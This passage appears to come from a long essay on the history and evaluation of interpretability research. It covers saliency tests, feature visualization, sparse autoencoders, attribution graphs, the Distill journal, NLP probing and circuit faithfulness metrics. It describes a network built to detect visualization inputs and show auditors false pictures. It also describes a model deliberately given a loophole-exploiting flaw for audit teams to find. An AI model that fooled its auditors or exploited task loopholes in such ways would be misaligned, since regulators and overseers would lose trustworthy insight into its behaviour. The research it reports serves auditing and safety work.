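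Researchers still use these checks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight-randomization test to the saliency maps of a new vision model and reports that the maps changed substantially, as they should.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, extended the same concern to feature visualization. They first built a network to deceive anyone who visualized it. They attached a small circuit to a unit that responded to feathers. The circuit included a detector that could tell photographs from the artificial images that appear during visualization, and it was right 99.49% of the time because those images start as noise and never look natural. The circuit passed on the feather unit's response when the input was a photograph, and the response of a unit for doughnuts when it was a visualization. A researcher who visualized the new unit would see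 a doughnut, although with real photographs it responded only to feathers.

With a small change, the team could make units display any picture they liked, such as the *Mona Lisa*. Altering every visualization in the last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, a different trick made all 512 units in a layer produce nearly the same picture, with no loss of accuracy. If such pictures were used in audits, as some have proposed, a company could hide part of a model's behaviour from a regulator who relied on them.

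Most networks have not been tampered with, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary one. They made a visualization for each category, such as "cat", and fed it back through the network. If the cat visualization captured how the network recognizes cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats. In the first two-thirds of the layers, its activations were about as similar to those from cat photographs as the activations from photographs of unrelated things were, and the similarity rose only in the last third. A synthetic cat could reasonably differ from a real one in fine texture, but the team expected more agreement in the middle layers, where units supposedly respond to parts of objects.

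They then proved a general limit on what feature visualizations can predict. A feature visualization approximates the input that activates a unit most, and at best a researcher also has the input that activates it least. Many functions share the same highest and lowest points but behave quite differently everywhere else. Without further knowledge of the function, no way of reading the pictures can guarantee a better prediction for a new image than guessing halfway between the highest and lowest activations. This holds even if the function is known to be a neural network.

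The proof concerns only worst-case guarantees, so the pictures may still be useful for the networks people actually train, and they did help Borowski's participants. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the pictures are useful for exploration but recommend against treating them as confirmation. They also advise researchers to look at real images, although other work has shown that a model's designer can manipulate those too.

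### Changing the model

Feature visualization worked less well for language models. Amodei recalls that Anthropic's team found some neurons that represented a single word or concept, but that the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of them. The team then used sparse autoencoders, which identify combinations of neurons, and found over 30 million features in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

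In 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude in which its researchers had artificially strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model kept bringing up the bridge, even in unrelated conversations, and anyone could see the effect by typing a question.

An intervention like this is stronger evidence than a picture, because a unit may respond to images of bridges without influencing what the model does next. If researchers change one feature and the model's behaviour changes in the way the feature's label predicts, they have evidence that the feature influences the behaviour. But strengthening a feature far beyond its normal level shows what it can do, which may differ from what it usually does. Removing the feature might also hardly change the behaviour if other features represent the bridge too.

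Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, are diagrams of the steps a model takes to reach a particular answer. In Amodei's example, someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates a feature for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" leads to Austin. The diagram is easy to follow but takes several steps to produce.

First, researchers train transcoders, networks that imitate some of the model's layers using features that people may be able to name. In the graph that *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) then describes, each piece of the input, each active feature and each possible output is a node. The contribution of one node to another is the first node's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. If the Texas feature had an activation of 4 and its connection to the output "Austin" had a strength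 of 0.5, it would contribute 2. Researchers delete the connections that contribute almost nothing, and human experts work out the final circuit from what is left.

The graph therefore describes a simplified copy of the model. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) notes that the copy also holds attention fixed. Attention is how a language model moves information from one word to another, so the graph can't explain why the model connected those particular words. People also have to group and label the features, which takes a lot of work.

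The Dallas graph is persuasive partly because it matches what a person would do. Readers already know that Dallas is in Texas, so the explanation seems right before anyone has tested it, just as saliency maps seemed right when they showed the outline of a bird. Interventions are a better test. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that when they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a study by Hanna and Ameisen (2026) of whether models plan rhymes in advance. They made the idea possible to disprove by requiring that the model represent the rhyming word before producing it and that this representation affect which word it produces.

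Newer software makes such checks easier. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a dashboard that shows the words and passages that most activate each feature, with an automatic description, and lets the user intervene on single features or groups. But there seems to be no counterpart to Borowski's experiment for attribution graphs or dashboards. Such a study might ask people to predict a model's answer after a researcher suppresses a feature, and compare those who have seen the graph with those who have seen only the question. The second group's scores would show how well people could predict the answer from what they already knew about Texas.

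Amodei describes a more practical test at Anthropic. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. A funder worried about AI risk would find this much more relevant than a picture of a curve, though Amodei does not say how well those teams would have done without the tools.

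### Whom did they persuade?

The early images reached the public. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) recalls that DeepDream "grew into a small art movement". Digital Trends' *Google Inceptionism may be cooler than the real thing* called the work "a fascinating leap forward". The article opened by crediting Google with training networks on millions of images, which was already routine by 2015, so its enthusiasm did not come from understanding what was new.

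Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Olah for 80,000 Hours, thought almost everyone had seen DeepDream by 2021. He recommended Olah's articles to listeners partly for their "beautifully and carefully designed images", and admitted he had not followed the articles completely. This suggests the images could interest an intelligent outsider in work he only partly understood, though it doesn't show that they convinced him the work would make AI safer.

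Amodei gives the most direct testimony from someone who controls funding. He writes that recent progress, especially the results on circuits and the tests on flawed models, made him feel that interpretability was close to a major breakthrough. He also presents Golden Gate Claude as the most memorable example of an intervention, in an essay that urges other companies to spend more on the field, so he expected the results to persuade others too. But Anthropic had backed the research from the start, so the visual appeal of the research may have had little effect on his own view.

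There is very little direct evidence about conference reviewers or foundation staff. Wieland Brendel, a senior author of the Borowski study and of the three later studies that tested feature visualization, acknowledges financial support from Open Philanthropy in both 2023 papers. The acknowledgements don't specify what the money was for, but the foundation was supporting one of the method's most persistent critics, which counts against the idea that foundations simply paid for attractive pictures.

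## How did interpretability research come to earn academic credit?

Striking pictures can make a researcher famous without getting them a university job. In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described Olah's opinion of how people got jobs in machine learning. Hubinger wrote it after long exchanges with Olah, but stressed that it was all his own interpretation of Olah's views.

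On this account, hiring, promotion and tenure depended on conference papers, which reviewers judged mostly by whether they set a new benchmark record and, more rarely, by whether they proved a theorem. A study of how an existing network recognizes curves could not set a benchmark record, because it did not change the network's accuracy.

Olah wanted to change this partly for the sake of safety. He hoped researchers would start designing systems from an understanding of why they work, instead of trying many things and keeping whatever raised a score. Hubinger reports that Olah drew an analogy with bridges. People who had only seen bridges made by piling up wood might not worry about a bigger pile, but once they had watched somebody analyse a bridge's structure, they would notice when nobody had done the analysis. Similarly, if it became normal for researchers to understand networks partly,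 what they still didn't understand might start to look alarming.

For that to happen, much of the field would have to change how it worked, and few people will do that if it ends their careers. Academic credit was therefore part of Olah's plan for safety, much as Dewey at Open Philanthropy had valued esteem because it could bring people into the field.

Olah thought researchers might switch to interpretability because they could stay relevant without huge amounts of computing power, many easy discoveries remained, and the work fitted traditional scientific virtues. He also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and biologists.

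Olah was probably a little too pessimistic. NeurIPS published Adebayo and colleagues' tests of saliency maps in 2018, although they set no record and their main result was that some popular methods failed. But a few such papers don't make a career path, and Olah was complaining about what the field usually rewarded.

### A journal for work that didn't count

Olah had already tried to provide another route. In March 2017 he and Shan Carter, both then at Google Brain, launched *Distill*, an online machine learning journal. In their launch announcement, Carter and Olah (2017) complained that many significant contributions had no venue and so didn't count as "real academic contributions". Traditional journals and conferences also could not print interactive diagrams. Hubinger describes *Distill* as an "adapter" between the usual way of evaluating research and the kind of research Olah wanted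 to see.

Distill needed hiring committees to recognize it as a journal. It obtained the serial number that libraries use to identify journals and registered with CrossRef, which gives articles permanent identifiers for citation. Its articles also appeared in Google Scholar. In the announcement *Distill*, Nielsen (2017), a member of the journal's steering committee, expected this to help authors receive academic credit.

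Distill used a fairly conventional review process with unconventional criteria. According to its instructions to authors, an editor took one to four weeks to decide whether a submission was suitable, and peer review then took about one to three months. Reviewers considered whether an article advanced the research community's discussion, how well it communicated, and whether it was honest about its weaknesses. An article could meet all these criteria without improving any benchmark score. Distill released the reviews of published articles, and readers could raise further objections after publication.

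Distill's editors also refused articles that closely matched work their authors had formally published elsewhere. They thought Distill could make unusual work legitimate only if people saw it as a primary academic publication, and they worried it would look like a place for blog posts accompanying "real" papers.

In a review of its first year or so, Distill (2018) counted 12 papers and over a million readers. The papers averaged 23 citations each, which would have put Distill in the top 2% of journals in a standard index. The editors admitted that the comparison was somewhat unfair, since a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish only papers that people will cite. The total was also only about 280 citations, so one or two popular articles could have accounted for much of it. Open Philanthropy helped fund a separate Distill Prize for clear explanations.

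Olah and colleagues' 2017 article on feature visualization, the activation atlas and the study of the curve neuron all appeared in Distill. This was awkward because Olah and Carter were editors of the journal publishing their research. The journal appointed an independent acting editor when an editor had a conflict of interest, but some critics still saw Distill as a way to promote the people who ran it.

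In July 2021 Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus, which later became indefinite. In the editorial, which Olah helped draft, the team wrote that they no longer believed the theory behind the journal. More liberal institutions seemed to take good articles seriously wherever they appeared, while more conservative ones remained unmoved even by articles in a journal like Distill. The team also no longer believed that the lack of a venue was the main obstacle to such articles, which often took more than 100 hours of work and required both scientific and design skills that few people had.

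The volunteer editors were also exhausted. With early articles, they often spent 50 hours or more improving a submission that they then had to accept or reject. Sometimes an editor contributed enough to be a co-author, but accepting the credit would have compromised the editor's independence. The team held back several articles by editors that it thought were valuable to readers, because publishing them might look corrupt.

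The editors now recommended self-publication for most articles. Their editorial gives no data on hiring or promotion, so its verdict on academic institutions is an impression, though one that went against their hopes. Saphra and Wiegreffe's history is consistent with that impression. They are academic researchers who take the Circuits articles seriously, but they still call them "a series of blogposts".

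### The field that already had reviewers

While Olah was trying to make interpretability publishable, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, were publishing it at ordinary conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe date focused studies of the linguistic structure inside neural networks to as early as 2016. Many of these researchers struggled to find an audience before 2018, when the field got its own workshop, BlackboxNLP.

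A workshop is a small meeting attached to a conference, with its own call for papers and reviewers. In *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), who organized this workshop, report 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups from people attending the main conference.

The best paper award went to Giulianelli and colleagues, who studied how language models make verbs agree with their subjects. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. The team trained a diagnostic classifier, a simple second model, to predict from a language model's internal state whether the subject was singular or plural. If the classifier is right about sentences it has not seen before, the internal state must contain that information in some form.

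Giulianelli's team used the classifier to study where and when the network represented whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. When the classifier made a mistake, they adjusted the network's internal state to make the classifier more likely to be right, and the network got better at modelling language. Anthropic produced the same kind of evidence six years later when it strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

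Other papers at the workshop also resembled the research on vision models. Poerner and colleagues generated sequences of words that strongly activated a chosen neuron, a rough equivalent of feature visualization for text. Zhang and Bowman found that a classifier could identify parts of speech quite accurately from the internal states of a network with random weights. The network hadn't learned any grammar, but its states still contained information about which words were nearby, and the classifier could learn to infer parts of speech from that. So a successful classifier doesn't prove that a network has learned grammar, just as a bird's outline in a saliency map doesn't prove that the map explains the model's decision.

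ACL, the leading NLP conference, gave interpretability its own track in 2020, so authors could expect specialist reviewers. In *ACL2020 Program Co-Chairs Report*, Chai, Schluter and Tetreault (2020) explained that understanding how the best models behaved had become critical as researchers kept pushing for better performance, but they did not mention catastrophic risk.

The interpretability track accepted 29 of 95 submissions, or 30.5%, according to ACL 2020's *General Conference Statistics* (2020). The rate for the whole conference was 22.7%, or 25.2% without the papers that authors withdrew or organizers rejected without review, which the track figures also leave out. At 25.2%, the interpretability track would have accepted about 24 papers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Interpretability was therefore at least about as publishable as the average topic at a leading conference,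 in the same year that Olah's group began the Circuits thread. A new track for theory and formalism received only 12 papers and accepted 5, so its reviewers don't seem to have been hostile to theory.

So interpretability did not need the AI safety community to become publishable, and academic standing alone would not have led funders to the mechanistic community. A foundation that wanted the interpretability research with the best academic credentials in 2020 could have funded the people publishing at ACL. The charity grants that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe went to mechanistic interpretability, whose credentials were weaker. Saphra and Wiegreffe don't compare the two communities' funding, though, and the older NLP community may have received some of this money too. Funders may also have been unaware of the NLP work, or may have thought that research on verb agreement had little to do with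 dangerous AI.

### How the two communities met

The split began with a difference between vision and language research. In 2020 many machine learning researchers treated images as the core of their subject and language as an application. Saphra found that papers at that year's ICML citing the main computer vision conference outnumbered those citing any ACL conference by more than three to one. Interpretability in vision mostly meant saliency maps, and Olah coined "mechanistic" to distinguish his approach, which was new in that field.

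Then the Circuits researchers moved to Anthropic and, in 2021, turned to language models, where other people had been asking similar questions for years. Many of those who joined them came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They often joined because they feared that language models threatened human survival. They discussed their results on websites such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the newcomers may have taken the absence of NLP researchers there as a lack of interest. Many NLP researchers didn't know about these discussions.

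When mechanistic researchers began to engage with academia, NLP researchers complained that they were rediscovering known results. Yonatan Belinkov, one of the founders of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one paper had failed to engage with about five years of earlier work. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year for reinventing probing, also called the diagnostic classifier method.

One example is activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies an internal activation from one run into the other and checks whether the output changes. If it does, that activation probably helped to cause the difference between the two outputs. In his popular guide to the field, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, credited the method to a 2022 paper, although two other teams had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. He also classed the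 method as mechanistic but the 2022 paper as non-mechanistic, which suggests that the boundary depended more on who did the research than on the techniques they used.

Duplicated work wastes time and can repeat old mistakes. By the time sparse autoencoders became popular, NLP researchers had spent years learning that information can be present in a network without affecting what it does. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the same lesson applies to sparse autoencoders, and that researchers should check their features by intervening on them.

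According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, the newcomers replied that detailed, mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. Their work did add something, and the best example may be the induction heads that Anthropic described in 2022. These are attention heads, the components that carry out a language model's attention. Given the text ABABA, induction heads and their partner heads find an earlier A and what followed it, then predict B. Earlier studies had described what individual heads did, and Anthropic's explained how pairs of heads worked together.

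Saphra and Wiegreffe say that these discoveries excited the NLP interpretability community. This praise is more convincing because Saphra had her own research at the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which gave her some reason to favour the older tradition.

### Influence without peer review

Anthropic published its account of induction heads on its own website, in its Transformer Circuits thread. The series began in 2021, after the Circuits thread in Distill had ended. Distill's editors had recommended roughly this kind of self-publishing, and it worked well for Anthropic. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the series with helping to make "mechanistic interpretability" a mainstream term.

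Sparse autoencoders allow a rough comparison between self-publication and peer review. Anthropic published its report on them on its own website in 2023, while a paper on the same method by Cunningham and colleagues went through peer review and appeared at ICLR in 2024. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the flurry of follow-up work to Anthropic's results. However, the two publications differed in much more than peer review, including the resources behind them and the size of their existing audiences.

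Self-publication is much easier for people who already have an audience. Olah had been well known since DeepDream, so researchers would read what his group posted on its website. A student with an equally good result might get few readers that way, and would need a conference's approval more. Peer review could therefore matter a great deal to the careers of people entering the field, even if it added little to the influence of the field's most prominent group.

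Some alignment researchers had a different reason to avoid journals and conferences. They feared that publishing could speed up dangerous capabilities. In a 2023 forum post, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan recommended deciding case by case whether to publish. If work seemed likely to advance capabilities, they suggested sharing it at first with only a few trusted people and organizations.

In 2019 Hubinger had described Olah's answer to the same worry. Olah accepted that interpretability would probably speed up AI progress, but he was willing to bet that the benefits would outweigh the harm. He thought the main question was whether people who understood their models could design better ones than an automated search could. If they could, progress would speed up, but the field would also move towards systems that people understood, which should help alignment considerably. If they couldn't,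 interpretability wouldn't bring that benefit, but it would do little to speed up progress and would still be useful for auditing models.

This argument seems too neat because it assumes that interpretability would speed up progress mainly by changing how the whole field designs models. A company could instead read about one useful mechanism, use it to improve its next model, and otherwise carry on as before. Progress would then speed up without the better understanding that was supposed to compensate for it.

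Keeping findings secret also has drawbacks. Researchers can't use a secret finding to get a job, and outsiders can't find the mistakes in it. NLP researchers, for example, couldn't point out that a result was already known if they never saw it.

### Into the conferences

Mechanistic interpretability researchers began to publish at academic conferences in 2023. One early paper, by Nanda and colleagues, was about grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones, then suddenly gets the new ones right after much more training. Other machine learning researchers had already reported grokking and wanted to know why it happened, so reviewers could find the paper interesting even if they weren't concerned about AI risk.

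Nanda's team trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. They then examined its weights and activations to find out how it did this, and concluded that it had learned to treat numbers as angles.

A 12-hour clock shows how the method works. Each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, so adding two numbers means adding two angles. The network can do this with a formula taught in school: cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. On the clock, 9 + 5 is 2, so 2 should get the highest score. The network scores each candidate answer *c* by the cosine of the angle for 9 + 5 − *c*. When *c* is 2, the angle is 12 hours, a full turn, and the cosine is 1. When *c* is 3, the angle is 11 hours, or 330 degrees, and the cosine is about 0.87, so the right answer wins by only a small margin.

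The network increases the margin by using several clocks that run at different speeds. Suppose a second clock turns five times as fast. For the right answer it makes five full turns, so its cosine is also 1 and the total score is 2. For the wrong answer 3 it turns 1,650 degrees, which is equivalent to 210 degrees. Its cosine is then about −0.87, so the total is 0. The real network used a handful of speeds, and the cosines all reached 1 together only for the right answer.

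This explanation suited peer review because it was specific enough to be shown wrong. Reviewers could ask whether the network's weights contained waves at these speeds and whether the network still worked without them. The network's performance collapsed when the team removed the waves they thought it was using, but it still worked when they removed everything else from its output. They also devised measurements showing that the network had built this method gradually while its accuracy on new examples was still poor, so the change was much less sudden than it seemed.

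The paper gave a definite, experimentally supported answer to a question other researchers were already asking, though it set no benchmark record. *Inductive Coherence*, the MIRI paper, gave its outside reviewers nothing similar, and they had trouble judging its significance. However, modular addition was an unusually convenient subject. Mathematicians understand it completely, so the team could recognize a correct method when they found one. Nobody has a comparable account of how to write a good essay, so it is much harder to know what to look for inside a model that writes essays.

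Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 23 formal publications for 2024, up from 9 for 2023 and 3 for 2022. Over the same period, publications under "explainable artificial intelligence" roughly doubled, from 934 to 1,963.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers mostly chose general machine learning conferences over NLP conferences, where interpretability specialists could have reviewed their work. Nanda conceded this during a panel at BlackboxNLP in 2023. One reason was ACL's preprint policy, which restricted what authors could post publicly around the time they submitted a paper. This inconvenienced researchers who were used to sharing results on forums immediately. ACL has since dropped the restriction.

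In 2024 ICML hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability. The organizer's announcement, *mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at icml 2024* (2024), called it the first academic workshop on the subject, which is true only if BlackboxNLP doesn't count. The announcement also called the workshop a "lagging indicator" of the field's growing legitimacy. That seems right, since researchers had used the label for four years and charities had already spent a lot of money on the work.

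The ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) used double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities. Reviewers assessed originality, technical strength and relevance to the workshop's topics. Prizes totaled $1,750, including $1,000 for the best paper. Saarland University's *Top Paper Prize at the ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2024) reports that second prize went to *InversionView*, which presents a method for reading information from a network's activations. Giulianelli and colleagues' prize-winning 2018 paper had the same aim.

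Acceptance at this workshop earned less credit than acceptance at the main conference because the workshop was non-archival, meaning that accepted papers did not count as formally published and could still be submitted elsewhere. For a young researcher, it was a way to get feedback and meet people, and perhaps to add a line to an application. Demand from students was already strong by then. In 2024 Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, remarked that people who had not yet started a PhD were most excited about mechanistic interpretability.

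The second workshop, at NeurIPS in 2025, drew over 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third. The series had no workshop at ICML that year, which is consistent with the rejection Amodei had heard about. It returned to ICML in 2026, with the third workshop scheduled for July in Seoul.

In 2024 the workshop's organizers turned away papers that a conference had already accepted, but the call for papers in Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) invited them, including papers from ICML itself. Presumably the organizers now expected ICML to accept enough mechanistic interpretability work to make this worthwhile.

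The two communities had also begun to study the same topics. One of the 28 full papers on BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* list for 2025 introduces CE-Bench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. Researchers working on this method, which Anthropic had made popular, could now compete for a higher score.

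## How did interpretability get numbers that could improve?

A higher score on a benchmark for sparse autoencoders is progress only if the score tracks how well people understand the network. ImageNet came with labels for its photographs, so anyone could count a classifier's mistakes. But nobody has a list of the true features inside a language model, so researchers can't simply mark an explanation right or wrong. Scoring the field on how well it catches dangerous models would require many dangerous models with known flaws.

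Researchers therefore measure something easier that they hope correlates with understanding. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark as "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field".

### Overlap with human labels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgement that a unit looks like a lamp detector with a calculation. They combined several collections of images in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, which parts showed a lamp, a leg, a striped texture and so on. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5% of image locations. They then compared the regions above that level with the labels for each of 1,197 concepts. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

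IoU = (pixels in both the unit's regions and the label) ÷ (pixels in either)

Suppose a unit's regions cover 100 pixels, the lamps cover 100, and 50 of these overlap. The IoU is 50/150, or 0.33. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if its IoU was above 0.04, which in this example requires 8 shared pixels (8/192 is about 0.042). A layer's score was the number of different concepts for which it had a detector.

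Bau and colleagues used this score to rank networks. ResNet came first, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They also used it to test whether single units are special, since earlier researchers had reported that random mixtures of units were just as meaningful. They replaced a layer's 256 units with random mixtures, which need not change the network's answers because the next layer can be adjusted to compensate. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

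The automatic labels were better for some layers than others. In the last layer tested, human raters accepted 71% of them, compared with 91% of human-written labels. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the 0.04 threshold is surprisingly low and given without justification, and that even the best examples in the paper reach only 0.30. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a unit whose regions cover about 0.5% of the locations can't score above 0.05 for a concept that fills 10% of them, however well it detects the concept. Bau and colleagues also report that other thresholds changed the counts but not the order of the networks. A more serious objection is that overlap doesn't show that the network uses the unit to recognize lamps. The ranking may also be a poor guide to what people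 can understand, because Zimmermann later ran experiments with human participants and found no newer model easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

The US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research helped pay for *Network Dissection*. Interpretability research that produced numerical scores could therefore get ordinary science funding without any connection to AI safety.

### How much of the model a circuit reproduces

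Researchers can measure a circuit's faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behaviour remains when they switch off everything else. The best-known example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Most of them worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and co-author Jacob Steinhardt had advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's papers.

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, fills in a missing name. In one example, the correct next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple method is to list the names so far, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that remains. They found 26 attention heads that seemed to do this. Some detect that "John" is a repeat, others turn attention away from "John", and a group called "name movers"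 copies the remaining name to the output. The 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144, though the paper describes the circuit as 1.1% of the model because it counts each head separately at every word position.

A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, or logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The full model averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of "Mary". To test the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name is a repeat. The average difference changed by 0.46, which gives:

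circuit alone = 3.56 − 0.46 = 3.10 (odds of about 22 to 1)

faithfulness = 3.10 ÷ 3.56 = 0.87

The circuit reproduced 87% of the model's performance, but the team had left all of GPT-2's MLPs running. MLPs are the layers of ordinary neurons that alternate with the attention layers. When the team removed every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. Nobody had explained what the MLPs contributed, so 87% is the score for 26 heads together with every MLP.

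A cruder circuit also scored better on faithfulness, even though it left out two kinds of head that the team had discovered, one that pushes against the right answer and one that acts as a backup. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1, or about 3%. The team had found the backups by removing all the name movers. They expected the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. Someone who judged circuits only by faithfulness would have preferred the cruder one and missed the backups.

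*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal version of the problem. A network has two components, A and B, that each copy the input, and its output is on if either component is on. Either component alone reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, and preferring the smaller explanation doesn't help because both are the same size. A researcher has to intervene on one component at a time. If she forces A on while the input is off, the output comes on, which she would not have predicted from B alone.

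Wang and colleagues used a similar check, which they called completeness. They removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and tested whether the two still performed alike. The two did when the heads were chosen at random, while the cruder circuit did much worse on this test. But when the team searched for the heads whose removal would make the circuit and the model differ most, they found a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the circuit's whole score.

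"Interpretability in the Wild" also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model discards repeated names, mentioning Mary twice should confuse it. With an extra sentence about Mary, GPT-2 wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally and 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. The paper acknowledges that someone could have found this trick without the circuit. But the prediction could have failed, so it is more informative than another percentage point of faithfulness.

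Later papers defined faithfulness in different ways, so their scores were hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues proposed a standard version in MIB, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) ÷ (full model − empty circuit)

The empty circuit is the model with every component switched off. If it still favoured "Mary" by 1, the score in the example would fall to 2.10/2.56, or 0.82. MIB also tests each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, so that nobody can raise a score by choosing a convenient size. One of its two summary scores is the average distance from perfect faithfulness, where 0 is best. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, random circuits scored 0.75 and several methods scored 0.03 or lower.

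A method that did well on that task could still do badly on another. Mueller and colleagues trained a separate model to contain a known circuit. The method with the best GPT-2 score, 0.02, was worse than random at identifying that circuit's connections (0.28 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect). The method is slow and they gave it fewer examples, which may partly explain its low score. The best method on this test scored 0.81.

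The indirect-object circuit is now so well known that it makes a poor test for some purposes. An AI system that appears to rediscover it may only have memorized it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 lists the circuit's parts and wrongly credits the research to Anthropic. MIB includes two heavily studied tasks and two that interpretability researchers had mostly ignored, partly to stop people from tuning their methods to a few famous examples.

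### Grading explanations by machine

A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features or more, too many for any team to study by hand. In 2023 Steven Bills and others at OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which used another AI system to do this kind of work. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses a later version of the method. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description, such as "mentions of bridges". It then reads new passages, some that activate the feature and some chosen at random, and uses the description to predict which ones activate it. The description's score is the share of correct predictions, so 17 correct out of 20 gives a score of 0.85.

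This takes few resources, and the result is easy to explain to an outsider. But the judge's only task is to predict when a feature is active, so a feature can score well without affecting the model's behavior. Karvonen and colleagues also note that the scores often don't distinguish between autoencoder designs.

### Fewer features or a better copy

A sparse autoencoder's features have to add up to a copy of the model's activations. Its designers want the copy to be accurate but to use few features at a time. In the basic version, training minimizes:

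loss = (squared error of the copy) + λ × (total strength of the active features)

The number λ sets how much sparsity matters. Suppose the true activations are (3, 4), and two features with strengths 2 and 1 give the copy (3, 3.5). The squared error is 0.25 and the total strength is 3. A third feature of strength 1 would make the copy exact. If λ is 0.1, adding it lowers the loss from 0.55 to 0.40, so training favours the third feature. If λ is 0.5, adding it raises the loss from 1.75 to 2.00, so training favours the less exact copy.

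Researchers then report the average number of active features alongside a measure of accuracy, such as loss recovered. If a language model's prediction error is normally 3, rises to 12 when researchers delete one layer's activations, and is 3.9 when they insert the autoencoder's copy instead, the copy avoids (12 − 3.9)/(12 − 3), or 90%, of the increase in error caused by deletion.

These two numbers made incremental research possible. A researcher could change the design, train it at several levels of sparsity and show that it produced a more accurate copy with the same number of features, without anyone having to inspect those features. Karvonen and colleagues list ten new variants, all from 2024, and say that most of this work aimed to improve the trade-off between the two numbers. Olah had complained in 2019 that studying a network could not set a benchmark record, but a new method for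 studying networks now could.

The table gives the order in which Karvonen and colleagues rank seven designs on the trade-off when fewer than 100 features are active.

| Rank | Design | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BatchTopK | Keeps the strongest features across a batch, so some inputs get more than others |
| 2 | TopK | Keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input |
| 3 | JumpReLU | Switches a feature off below a learned threshold |
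| 4 | Gated | Decides separately whether a feature is active and how strongly |
| 5 | Matryoshka | Nests small dictionaries inside larger ones |
| 6 | P-annealing | Changes the sparsity penalty during training |
| 7 | ReLU | The basic version above |

BatchTopK and Matryoshka both began as posts on the Alignment Forum in 2024 and later became papers. Plotting the trade-off was useful on the forum and at conferences because readers could see at once which curve was higher.

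A better trade-off doesn't necessarily mean more understandable features. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could give every activation its own feature. It would then explain nothing, even though it copied every activation perfectly with only one feature active at a time.

Sparsity can also distort the features an autoencoder learns. A pig is a mammal, so an autoencoder with separate features for "pig" and "mammal" has to activate both for a pig. It can activate only one if it instead learns "pig" and "mammal except pigs". The second feature still looks like a mammal detector when tested on dogs and horses, but it fails on pigs. Researchers call this feature absorption. An auditor who relied on such a feature would get no warning of the exceptions.

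### Did better copies mean better features?

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench, which scores sparse autoencoders on eight measures. They trained and scored over 200 autoencoders, covering seven designs, on small language models, mainly Google's Gemma-2-2B. One measure, sparse probing, picks the one or few features whose average activation differs most between, say, positive and negative reviews, then checks how well a simple classifier can sort reviews using only those features. Another, RAVEL, tests whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still answers that Parisians speak French.

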